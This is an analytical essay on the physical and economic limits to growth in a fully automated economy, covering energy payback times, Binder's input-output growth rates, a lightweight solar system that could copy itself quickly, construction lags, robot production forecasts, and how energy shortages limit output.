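Energy analysts often use a different measure, energy return on investment, which is the energy a plant delivers over its lifetime divided by the energy needed to build, run and dismantle it. If all the energy input comes at the start, the return equals the plant's lifetime divided by its payback time, so a panel with a 30-year life and a one-year payback time has a return of 30. Extending the panel's life to 60 years would double the return but would hardly help a fast-growing fleet, because nearly all its panels would be only a few years old.

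Pearce (2008) derived this growth bound in *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*. He treated all the world's reactors as one large plant and showed that if it grew at a rate of 1 divided by the payback time, its growth would consume all the energy it produced. For example, if the payback time is five years, an industry growing by 20% a year supplies no net energy. Pearce called this a cannibalistic effect, and it became known as energy cannibalism. The same algebra applies to emissions, since a low-carbon industry that grows too fast emits as much during construction as it saves in operation.

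Pearce calculated that nuclear power would have to grow by 10.5% a year from 2010 to 2050, from 349 gigawatts to almost 19,000, to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand. An energy payback time of ten years would limit growth to 10% a year.

The ten-year figure is doubtful. It comes from 1985 estimates that range from 1.5 to 12 years in Europe and from 5.5 to 92 years in the United States, for the same grade of uranium ore. When Pearce was writing, American plants also enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which used at least 24 times as much electricity as the centrifuges that have since replaced it. He also counted energy use over a reactor's whole life, including decommissioning, but energy that a reactor needs in 40 years' time does little to slow the construction of the next one.

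In *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, Kessides and Wade (2011) based a model on this difference in timing. They compared coal and wind power in Japan, with each industry putting 20% of its net output into new plants.

| | Coal | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Energy return on investment | 6 | 6 |
| Average output as a share of capacity | 75% | 20% |
| Payback time (years) | 0.15 | 3.39 |
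| Licensing and construction (years) | 4 | 1 |
| Doubling time (years) | 1.3 | 28.5 |

The coal plant and the wind farm both return six units of energy for each unit used to build and run them. The coal plant uses most of that energy gradually, as it runs, while the wind farm uses most of it before it generates any power. With a payback time of 3.39 years, reinvesting 20% of the wind farm's output allows growth of 0.059 per year. Replacing turbines after 30 years reduces that by 0.033, and construction time reduces it slightly more, to about 0.024 per year.

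The data come from a 2002 report, and Kessides and Wade warned that the wind figures were already well out of date. If wind farms had an energy payback time of one year, the doubling time in their model would be about five years. Their comparison also favors coal because it counts only the energy used to obtain and burn the coal, not the energy in the coal itself.

A payback time for one technology may still leave out much of the energy that growth requires. In *Energy returns and the long-run growth of global industrial society*, Jarvis argues that energy and the rest of the economy are too interconnected for anyone to estimate returns reliably below the global scale. World energy use has grown by about 2.5% a year, and his simple model of it implies that infrastructure returns only twice the energy invested in it, over about 40 years. That is a net gain of one unit per unit invested in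 40 years, or 2.5% a year, which matches the observed growth. But these figures describe an economy that consumed most of its output, so they do not show how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

### Payback times across the whole economy

Input-output tables are another way to include the rest of the economy. In the fourth part of his series, Binder uses them to calculate a payback time for every industry. A steel mill contains steel, for example, and so do the machines and materials that go into building it. The steel industry's payback time is how long its mills must run to make all that steel. Each industry's payback time sets an upper limit on growth, just as energy payback time does.

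The calculation assumes robot labour, emergency use of equipment and no capital that exists only for human workers. It compares today's energy mix with an economy that runs entirely on electricity from large solar plants.

| Industry | Payback time, today's mix (years) | Payback time, solar economy (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
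| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| **Maximum growth rate, whole economy (per year)** | **1.15** | **0.48** |

The power industry's payback time rises almost twentyfold, partly because in the solar economy the industry has to supply all the energy used to build its plants. Much of that energy now comes from fuel that steelworks, cement kilns and trucks burn directly. Solar plants also need more equipment per unit of electricity, but they do not take 20 times as much energy to build.

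The fall in the maximum growth rate does not depend on which industry supplies the energy. At 1.15 per year the economy doubles in about seven months, and at 0.48 per year it doubles in about 17 months. The power industry's payback time alone would limit the solar economy to 0.64 per year, but the limit for the whole economy is lower because suppliers also need new factories.

Energy is the tightest constraint on growth in both cases, but not the only one. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate with today's methods would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. The industries that make machinery and steel would then limit growth. An economy that started from solar power would gain much more from cheaper energy, since its growth rate could roughly triple before it reached the same limit.

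### Solar, wind and nuclear economies in the earlier estimate

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains a separate set of estimates, based on the US government's cost projections for each technology. It replaces the whole grid with one source at a time and gives these maximum growth rates per year:

| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
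| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The fossil-fuelled economy in the same calculation grows at 0.79, or at 0.58 if extracting oil and gas takes five times as much capital.

Batteries cut the solar growth rate by about a third, and four hours of storage would not last through the night. Factories would have to stop after dark or the economy would need more batteries, and either would slow growth further. Nuclear plants avoid this problem, but their costs hardly fall. The table also leaves out construction time, which matters more for reactors than for solar panels.

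The solar-with-battery rate of 0.45 is close to the 0.48 in Binder's later calculation mostly by coincidence. The economy in the earlier calculation still maintains offices and driver's cabs, which is one reason it grows at 0.79 with fossil fuels instead of the later calculation's 1.15. Solar power at 2030 costs reduces the 0.79 rate by 14% without batteries and 43% with them. In the later calculation, solar power reduces growth by 58%, even though the power industry consists only of solar panels.

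Removing capital for human workers cannot explain that difference, because it should make any economy grow faster. More likely, the two calculations use different costs for solar plants or different amounts of electricity to replace fuel. In the earlier one, each unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, so electricity demand rises by only 42%. That ratio is reasonable for vehicles, since electric motors waste much less energy than engines, but switching furnaces to electricity saves far less. If replacing each unit of fuel took a full unit of electricity, demand would rise by about 126%, and the economy would need many more solar plants.

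### A solar system designed to copy itself quickly

Solar plants now have to last 25 years or more, and most of a panel's weight serves to protect it for that long. A fast-growing economy has little use for such durability. Binder therefore asks how quickly a solar power system could return the energy used to build it if it used as little material as possible and every part had to last only one year. He allows for decades of engineering progress but not for molecular-scale manufacturing. Fossil fuel and nuclear plants could in principle return their energy about as fast, but he sets them aside because fossil fuels are finite and add carbon dioxide to the air, and reactors take a long time to build.

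The energy savings come mainly from using less material. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy chemically required to turn ore into metal, so they could cut their energy use per tonne by at most about half, while the thickness of a panel can change by far more.

Binder's panel is a plastic film that machines unroll across the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, staples included, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass-covered panel. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, replace the silicon. Each is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The plastic sheets around them account for about half the energy needed to make the panel.

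Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules. In a sunny place, it receives an average of 200 watts over day and night, converts a quarter of that to electricity and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring. The remaining 40 watts repay the energy used to make the film in 1.2 days.

Storage and transmission account for most of the energy invested in the system. The table covers a design that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres.

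| Component | Energy to build (megajoules per watt delivered) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, voltage converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| **Whole system** | **0.90** | **10.4** |

Building the panels takes more energy here than in the previous calculation because the system needs extra ones to make up for losses in storage and transmission. The long-distance line accounts for about half the total, mainly because of its steel towers and aluminium wires. If factories stood next to the panels, the payback time would fall to 4.3 days.

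Storage uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metallic iron when they charge and release energy as the iron rusts. They return about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85 to 90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage. The largest energy input to an iron-air battery is the first charge, and the user never recovers part of that energy.

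Storage also reduces the metal needed for transmission lines. A line without storage has to carry the midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs 2.5 times as much conductor. With a 1,000-kilometre line, the design without storage has an energy payback time of 12.3 days, which is longer than that of the design with storage.

### Counting the factories

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the system to double in about a week. But the smelters, wire mills and chip plants that make the parts also take energy to build, and fast growth makes it much harder to spread that energy over the parts they produce.

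For example, Binder estimates that building a light, short-lived aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 terajoules. Producing the 810 tonnes of aluminium it makes each year takes about 62 terajoules, so 16 days of production takes as much energy as building the cell. If the cell ran for decades, the energy used to build it would be negligible by comparison. But when the number of cells grows at a rate g, their average age is only 1/g, and the construction energy attributed to each tonne of aluminium rises in proportion to g.

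The same applies to all 36 processes in the supply chain. The payback time is then a + bg, where a is the 10.4 days calculated above. To find b, Binder multiplies each process's contribution to those 10.4 days by the time its plant takes to break even, then adds up the results. Aluminium smelting contributes about 3 days and has a break-even time of 16, so it adds 46 to a total of 154. At the maximum growth rate, g × (a + bg) = 1, or

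154g² + 10.4g − 1 = 0,

with g measured per day. The solution is 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Time spent processing materials, building the factories and waiting for the first sunrise raises it to 16 days.

Binder's factories are mostly one to six times lighter than present ones, relative to their output, and he again used Claude to estimate their designs and building times. With the capital intensity of present-day factories, which does not depend on those designs, the doubling time before delays is 32 days instead of 13. Slow transport also has a limited effect. If materials lost 12 days at every step of the supply chain, the doubling time would be no more than about a month.

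### Unproven parts and scarce elements

Several parts of this system do not yet exist in the required form. Nobody makes perovskite tandem panels on a large scale. The best laboratory cells of this type convert 28% of sunlight, and Binder expects finished panels to convert 22 to 25%. His design assumes 25% efficiency and panels that last a year outdoors, protected by a few thin films.

A shorter lifetime would matter little at the maximum growth rate. If the whole system lasted only two months but doubled every 16 days, replacing worn-out parts would add about 8% to construction, because most parts would be only weeks old. An increase in the energy needed to make the panels would matter more. If they took ten times as much energy to make, the system's payback time would rise from 10 to about 27 days, still far below a year.

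The batteries depend on an iron-based catalyst that researchers have shown to work for hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder considers the catalyst's durability the biggest open assumption in the storage design. Simpler catalysts would lower the efficiency from 55% to about 50%, so the system would need somewhat more panels.

The storage assumption is weaker. The energy figures imply that the batteries hold about 12 hours of average output, enough for a night but not for several cloudy days. Three days of storage would roughly double the payback time, to about 20 days, and a month of storage would raise it to about four months. Building extra panels or connecting distant regions would probably be cheaper than storing a month of power, but would also add costs. Storage is also far behind panels at present. Ember estimates that the batteries installed worldwide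 in 2025 could move only 14% of that year's new solar output from midday to other hours.

The perovskite contains caesium and iodine, which would run short almost immediately. A 100-terawatt system would need about 0.31 million tonnes of caesium, but known reserves are at most 0.19 million. It would also need 9.1 million tonnes of iodine, but reserves are 6.3 million. Caesium would run out at about 60 terawatts and iodine at about 70. Growth from humanity's present 18 terawatts would use up the caesium in less than two doublings, or about four weeks at the maximum growth rate. Manufacturers would also have to recover both elements from old panels every year.

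Iodine is plentiful in seawater, though extracting it would cost more. Binder expects that designs without caesium are possible but does not calculate how well they would work. The perovskite layers account for only about 7% of the energy used to make the panel, so a replacement could take several times as much energy to make without much effect on the payback time. The replacement would still have to be nearly as efficient and survive outdoors.

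### A physical limit and a forecast

The 16-day figure applies only to the power system. Robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder considers them harder to analyse from basic physics. With today's production methods, the whole economy could grow at only about 1.5 per year even if energy were free. A power system that could double in two weeks would therefore grow much more slowly than that, limited by the other industries, unless they improved as much as it had.

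The existence of a design that could grow this fast is also little evidence that anyone will build it. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The comment is fair, especially for the solar design, which assumes abundant robot labour and decades of engineering.

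The physical calculation weakens one objection to very fast growth. The one-year payback time of a solar panel mostly reflects the decision to make panels that last for decades, though critics sometimes treat it as a law of nature. Even if the true payback time were five times the 10-day estimate, energy payback would still allow a doubling in about five weeks, before counting factories and delays. But an economy's first solar plants would have to use panels that factories can already make, and with those the whole economy would take about 17 months to double.

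## Why construction time and today's industrial mix delay the first doublings

Most of the growth rates so far are for an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth and can use new capital almost immediately. But in an economy that had only just reached full automation, buildings would take months or years to finish, and most industries would make things that are not useful for building more industry.

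### How a construction lag slows growth

Suppose that an economy's capital, K, can produce AK of new capital a year, and that the economy reinvests everything. Without delays, K grows at the rate A. If there is a construction lag of τ years, the capital that starts work today comes from materials that builders committed τ years ago, when the economy was smaller:

dK/dt = A K(t − τ).

If K grows steadily at a rate g, the stock τ years ago was e^(−gτ) times today's. Substituting this and dividing both sides by K gives

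g = A e^(−gτ).

Because g is on both sides of the equation, the simplest way to solve it is by trial and error. For A = 0.8 and a lag of one year, g = 0.49 works, since e^(−0.49) is about 0.61 and 0.8 × 0.61 is about 0.49.

| Construction lag (years) | g if A = 0.8 (per year) | Doubling time (years) | g if A = 1.6 (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.60 | 0.4 |
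| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 2.6 | 0.37 | 1.9 |

Doubling A would double the growth rate if there were no lag, but with a two-year lag it raises growth only from 0.38 to 0.54 per year. A 1% rise in A raises g by 1/(1 + gτ) per cent. When the lag is much shorter than the doubling time, gτ is close to zero and growth rises almost in proportion to A. When the lag is at least as long as the doubling time, better machines help much less, because so much of the time is taken up by the lag. Even if A rose a hundredfold, from 0.8 to 80, growth with a two-year lag would rise only fivefold, to 1.9 per year.

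Today's economy grows so slowly that construction time hardly matters. With growth rate g and construction lag τ, e^(gτ) − 1 units of capital are tied up in unfinished projects for every unit in use. At 3% growth and a two-year lag, that is about 6% of the working stock. In the fast-growing economy with A = 0.8 and the same lag, it is 112%, so more capital would be in unfinished projects than in working factories and power plants.

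*Retarded-advanced Differential Equation in Optimal Economic Growth Models* credits the old idea of a delay between investment and finished capital goods to the economists Jan Tinbergen and Michał Kalecki. Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, added a fixed delay to a model in which output is proportional to capital. He proved that the economy still has a single steady growth path but approaches it in waves. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) explains that past investment also affects later growth, since an uneven history of investment makes today's capital stock uneven. A burst of orders becomes a burst of new factories after the construction delay, and those factories then add to the next round of building.

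In practice some projects finish early and others late, so *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) spreads the delays around a typical length. Without delays, the economy in its example grows at about 0.67 per year. A typical delay of 18 months reduces growth to 0.41 per year, roughly 60% of the original rate. The same equations give half the original rate for a three-year delay. A fixed delay reduces growth slightly more, to 0.38 and 0.28 in the two cases, because no project finishes early and starts contributing. The paper puts typical delays at a few years and correctly concludes that they would slow growth by a constant factor, though that factor could well be two.

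### How long new capital waits

Builders do not commit all their materials on the day they break ground. If a factory takes six months to build, the foundations wait six months to become useful and the last machines hardly wait at all. The average lag is therefore about half the construction time, as *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out. For a project that takes C years, with spending spread evenly, the lag equation has a simple solution:

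g = ln(1 + AC) / C.

With A = 0.8 and projects of two years, growth is 0.48 per year, almost the same as for a fixed one-year lag.

In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if cost is no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. Binder cites 168 days for the same factory, but that covers only construction. The eight-month figure is the better guide to growth, because a factory produces nothing until its machines have been tested. At eight months per project, the formula gives 0.64 per year, a third faster than at two years.

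Binder's input-output calculation allows different lags for structures and equipment. At emergency use, his growth rate of 0.79 per year without lags falls to 0.66 with average lags of half a year for structures and about five weeks for equipment. With lags of two years for structures and half a year for equipment, it falls to 0.46. If each industry has its own lag, based on the fastest building times on record, the rate is 0.68. Some steps are hard to shorten, since concrete and furnace linings have to cure and an advanced chip currently takes about 90 days to pass through a factory.

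### Construction lags and queues

Delivery times for heavy electrical equipment are now much longer than these lags. *The Great Power Up*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists two to four years for large gas turbines and one to three for large transformers. Most of that time is spent waiting for work on an order to start. Binder's calculation leaves out this wait and includes only the time needed to make a large transformer, which he estimates at about three months.

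A queue for transformers does not tie up materials, because the steel and copper for a waiting order are still in the ground or in use elsewhere. An economy that doubled every year could therefore live with a permanent three-year queue, provided that buyers ordered eight times as many transformers as they currently needed and manufacturers doubled their output every year. Growth would slow if transformer output failed to keep up with the rest of the economy, and the length of the queue would then be only a symptom of that shortfall.

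Order backlogs delay the start of the boom. Suppose turbine makers have three years' worth of orders at their present rate of production. If their output doubles each year from the outset, they clear the backlog in 1.6 years. If output stays flat for a year until the first new factories open, and then doubles each year, they need almost 2.3 years. A new customer waits that long unless it can outbid others or use a different kind of power plant.

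Leaving queues out of the long-run rate is therefore reasonable if manufacturers can expand, but so far they have been slow to do so. Foley & Lardner observed in 2026 that turbine makers were adding capacity, but not fast enough to meet demand. The manufacturers' caution may be sensible in an ordinary economy, where a boom can end before a new factory has paid for itself. Under full automation, they would have more reason to expand and no shortage of workers. But if the turbine shortage had another cause, such as a scarce part or slow testing, the queue would be evidence of a lasting limit.

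A queue can also turn into a construction lag. If a solar farm is complete except for one transformer, all its other equipment sits idle until the transformer arrives. In the lag equation with A = 0.8, increasing the average wait from six months to a year lowers growth from 0.59 to 0.49. Good planning would avoid much of this delay, but an economy growing twentyfold in five years would be hard to plan.

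### Why the first doubling takes longest

Even a simple economy with one industry is slow to start growing. With A = 0.8, a two-year lag and nothing under construction at the beginning, no new capital arrives for two years. It then arrives at a constant rate for the next two years, because it comes from investment made before the economy began to grow. The first doubling takes 3.25 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.8. A real economy always has some projects under way, so its growth would start less abruptly.

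A bigger reason for the slow start is that hardly any of today's capital belongs to an automated economy. Suppose that investors build a separate automated sector from nothing. The sector reinvests all its own output, so it grows at the rate g, and it also receives a share s of today's GDP every year. If GDP is Y and the rest of the economy stays the same size, then

dK/dt = gK + sY, which gives K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1).

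To produce as much as the whole economy does now, the sector needs κY of capital, where κ is the capital–output ratio, or the capital intensity of the economy as a whole. It reaches that size after

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gκ/s) years.

About 18% of American GDP goes into private investment, including 13% of GDP into physical capital such as buildings and equipment. That 13% is a rough upper limit on s, because the automated sector could make little use of other parts of GDP, such as restaurant meals and haircuts. The table uses a capital–output ratio of 3, close to the American figure.

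| Share of GDP diverted | Years to match today's output, g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 6.5% | 9.0 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

Halving the share from 13% to 6.5% adds 1.1 years when the growth rate g is 0.6. It could never add more than one doubling time, or 1.2 years, because a sector that receives half as much is always half the size it would have been, which puts it one doubling behind. Halving the growth rate from 0.6 to 0.3 matters much more, adding 2.4 years at a share of 13% and ten years at a share of 0.1%.

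So a small group of investors could start the process without the whole economy's support, though they would have to wait longer. But the formula assumes that they can buy what they need, because it treats a dollar of GDP as a dollar of robots, lathes or power plants. Today's economy makes few lathes and hardly any robots, and it cannot quickly switch to making them instead of other products.

### Moving from today's industries to the fastest-growing mix

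Binder modelled this switch with US data for 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its existing capital allows. As in the calculation of the maximum rate, production methods stay fixed, and any output left after materials, replacement and consumption can become new capital. But consumption stays at its present level instead of being set to zero.

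The planner wants the largest possible economy at the end of the period. Which product the planner wants most of by then hardly matters, because according to the turnpike theorem, the best plan over a long enough period is to move quickly to the fastest-growing mix of industries, stay there, and switch to the desired product only near the end, much as a driver on a long journey goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

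Machinery and metals are a tiny part of today's economy compared with what fast growth requires, so the planner expands them first, and both double within months. Construction grows somewhat more slowly, and power supply is the slowest of the key industries. Every other industry already uses a lot of power, so little is left for new uses, and adding more takes a lot of capital. Because everything needs energy, Binder uses utility output as his best single measure of the economy's size.

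| Scenario | Maximum growth rate (per year) | Years until power supply doubles | Until it quadruples | Until it is eight times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current use of equipment | 0.57 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing at cost, current use | 0.53 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing at cost, emergency use | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With emergency use, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix, and its doubling time is close to the one-year minimum.

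The table leaves out construction lags. A lag of half a year in every industry lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to 4.1. The increase is more than three times the lag itself, probably because the expansion takes several rounds of building and the lag recurs in each one. New machine tools have to be in place before they can make more machinery, and that machinery has to be ready before it can make equipment for power plants.

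Scrapping assets that a growing economy does not need would save little time. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, but people are using most of them, and much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for making steel. Even recovering an unrealistically high share of the materials would make power supply double only a few months sooner.

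People might not notice goods rapidly becoming more abundant in these first years. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would reopen and might even hire more people while the boom lasted.

### How much people consume and save

The planner in the basic model never lets consumption rise, so investment takes a growing share of output as the economy expands, passing 60% by the second year and approaching 90% by the fourth. Binder acknowledges that no real economy would do this for long.

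He therefore tried limiting investment to a fixed share of GDP and keeping consumption of each product at or above its present level. The table combines these limits with construction lags and assumes emergency use of equipment.

| Limit on investment | First doubling of power supply, no lag (years) | First doubling, half-year lag | Second doubling, half-year lag | First doubling, one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
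| No limit | 2.4 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 50% of GDP | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Investing more than about 70% of GDP does not shorten it, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster at first. The investment share has a larger effect on later doublings. With a half-year lag, lowering the limit on investment from 50% to 30% of GDP lengthens the first doubling by about a quarter and the second by about 40%.

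How much an automated economy would save is hard to predict. In the standard model, due to the economist Frank Ramsey, a planner weighs consumption now against greater consumption later, and chooses a growth rate of

g = (r − ρ) / η.

Here r is the return on reinvested output, which in this economy equals the maximum self-reproduction rate, ρ is the planner's impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When ρ is small, the economy reinvests about 1/η of its output. Published estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, so the economy would reinvest between half and nearly all of its output. In an illustrative case, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that this saving behavior lowers long-run growth from 0.59 to 0.32 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.2 years.

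Competition could push saving well above what one cautious planner would choose. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will be more than twice as large as the second after two years. But people who expected a war or another catastrophe might see little point in saving, and people would be tempted to spend more on attractive new products. The evidence for η comes from people with ordinary incomes who face ordinary interest rates, so it is a weak guide to an economy that doubles every year or two.

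### What the transition model leaves out

The planner knows the future and makes no mistakes, so four to five years is close to the best the economy could do under these assumptions. Real investors would need time to be convinced. Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption are "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when estimating the date of the boom, but a delay of a few years would be about as long as the first doubling, so it matters a lot for forecasts of the decade after full automation.

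The model does not include permits either. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* describes zoning, land-use approvals and environmental permits as a major source of friction for American data centres, separate from the queue for grid connections. A permit that takes three years mostly acts like a queue, since developers can apply early and few materials sit unused in the meantime. A fixed number of permits is a more serious problem, because repeated doubling would be impossible if an office approved the same number of power plants every year. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-out but not to stop it, because the places that allowed it would soon become much richer than the rest.

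Builders would also need time to learn. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centre construction, finds that genuine delays often happen when inexperienced developers set overly optimistic schedules. Nearly everyone in a robot construction industry would be new to it at first. Binder accepts that early lags could be longer than those he assumes for a mature industry.

The model leaves out one effect that would shorten the first doubling. It begins with the American economy of 2017, but companies would start buying robots and building factories for them before full automation. The more the economy had already shifted towards machinery and power, the shorter the first doubling would be. Binder does not estimate the size of this effect, which could cancel out much of the delay from inexperience.

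Automation might also be nearly complete but leave a few tasks to people. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold, or more than four doublings, before it ran out of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. The argument works well if those tasks are easy to learn, like loading unusual packages. But if they take years of training, a shortage of qualified people could delay even the first doubling while millions look for work.

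### How fast robot production could grow

Of all the parts of the transition, robot production starts from the smallest base. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They consider the trend unreliable because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, at about 81,000 a year, was doubling every ten months, while production of industrial robot arms, a mature product, took about eight years to double.

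One scenario assumes that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. In past surges of demand, most of them in wartime, yearly growth multipliers rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to robots gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. An estimate based on factories and parts is lower. Building the factories would take much of the first year, but they do not seem to be the main obstacle, since making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

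The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement at a joint. If robot makers could buy the world's entire current supply, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chip-making does, so Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase output by 10 to 30 times. They conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. Hands with many more joints could triple the number of reducers in each robot and lower all these figures.

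In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd estimates potential robot production from the weight of cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kilograms in total. If car factories could turn half that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make nearly a billion a year, which Todd thinks might be possible in under five years. If the factories could not be converted, and robot production doubled every year from 10,000, it would take 17 years to reach a billion a year. He expects advanced AI to speed up the process by a factor of two to ten.

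Weight is probably the wrong measure, because a car plant has plenty of steel but not the gears that robots need. Making a billion humanoids a year would require about 2,000 times the present output of some types of gear reducer. Todd himself suggested that a particular part might become the bottleneck. One reader, who considered robots far harder to make than cars, thought large-scale production would take 20 years.

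Banks expect much slower growth. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts 13 million humanoids in use by 2035 and a billion by mid-century, a doubling about every two and a half years between those dates. The bank expects the price of a robot to fall from about $200,000 to $50,000 by 2050, which is still more than the $30,000 that Binder assumes from the start.

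In Binder's transition model, robots pass 20 million about four years after full automation and number in the hundreds of millions after eight, with emergency use of equipment. He considers this broadly in line with the Epoch AI estimates, but the match is looser than that suggests. If production doubles every year, then to reach 20 million robots after four years, factories must be making about 7 million robots a year by the end of the third year. That is within the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible but more than twice what they call clearly achievable. Their figures also cover the whole world, while Binder's model covers only the United States.

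However, Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build other robots. Full automation would remove the reliance on human workers and add a large new source of labour. If robot production were still only half of what Binder expects, it would be about a year behind at his growth rates. The robots would then be late for the expansion of machinery and metals, which takes only months in his model, and this would also delay the power plants that depend on both.

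## How far a shortage of energy holds back total output

The doubling time of about 17 months for a solar-powered economy assumes that energy supply grows as fast as everything else. If energy falls behind, the loss of output depends on how well businesses can manage with less.

### Energy intensity

Energy intensity is the energy an economy uses per unit of output. In continuous rates, output growth equals the growth of energy use plus the rate at which energy intensity falls. With ordinary annual percentages, the changes multiply instead of adding. If output grows by 30% in a year while energy intensity falls by 2%, energy use rises by about 27% (1.30 × 0.98 = 1.274). After ten years at these rates, output is 14 times as large and energy use 11 times. If energy supply grew by only 3% a year, energy intensity would have to fall by 21% a year for output to grow by 30%.

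A fast industrial boom could instead raise the energy used per unit of output. Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro (2025), in *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution*, report that output per kilowatt-hour in England and Wales fell from about $0.21 before industrialisation to $0.11 in its early phase, and then recovered only to about $0.13. With the fall from $0.21 to $0.11, doubling output took almost four times as much energy. Italy industrialised later and saw no such fall. In today's advanced economies, output per unit of energy has risen almost linearly for 40 years.

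Contucci and colleagues blame the British fall on engines that people built before they understood the science, and warn that AI could cause a similar one. The mix of industries is a more direct concern for an economy that copies itself. Rich countries have saved energy partly by moving from heavy industry into services, whereas Binder's fastest-growing economy moves into construction and machinery.

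This relationship is true by definition, so it cannot show what happens when energy runs short. Output might stall, or businesses might find ways to use less energy.

### Two opposite answers from one formula

Energy costs about 6% of output in a typical rich economy, so one view is that a shortage matters little. This view rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, which implies that in an efficient economy a small change in the supply of an input changes output in proportion to that input's share of costs. Businesses buy energy until another dollar's worth adds only a dollar to what they produce, so losing the last few units reduces output by little more than the price of those units. By this rule, 10% less energy means 0.6% less output.

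The opposite view is that nothing moves, melts or computes without energy, so 10% less energy means 10% less output.

Both results follow from the same production function. Let E be energy and X all other inputs combined, with each, like output Y, set to 1 today. If energy's share of costs is s, then

Y = [s E^(−k) + (1 − s) X^(−k)]^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of energy doubles relative to other inputs, businesses use 29% less energy per unit of those inputs when σ is 0.5, but only 7% less when σ is 0.1. At σ = 0 they cannot substitute, and the scarcer input limits output. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Y = E^s X^(1−s), and energy's share of costs stays constant.

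For a very small shortage, the elasticity σ hardly matters. Losing 1% of energy reduces output by about 0.06% whether σ is 0.2 or 0.5. Losing half of it reduces output by 4% if σ is 1, 15% if σ is 0.2 and 50% if σ is zero.

To see what a lasting shortage would do to growth, suppose energy supply stays fixed while everything else multiplies. When σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling of

(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)).

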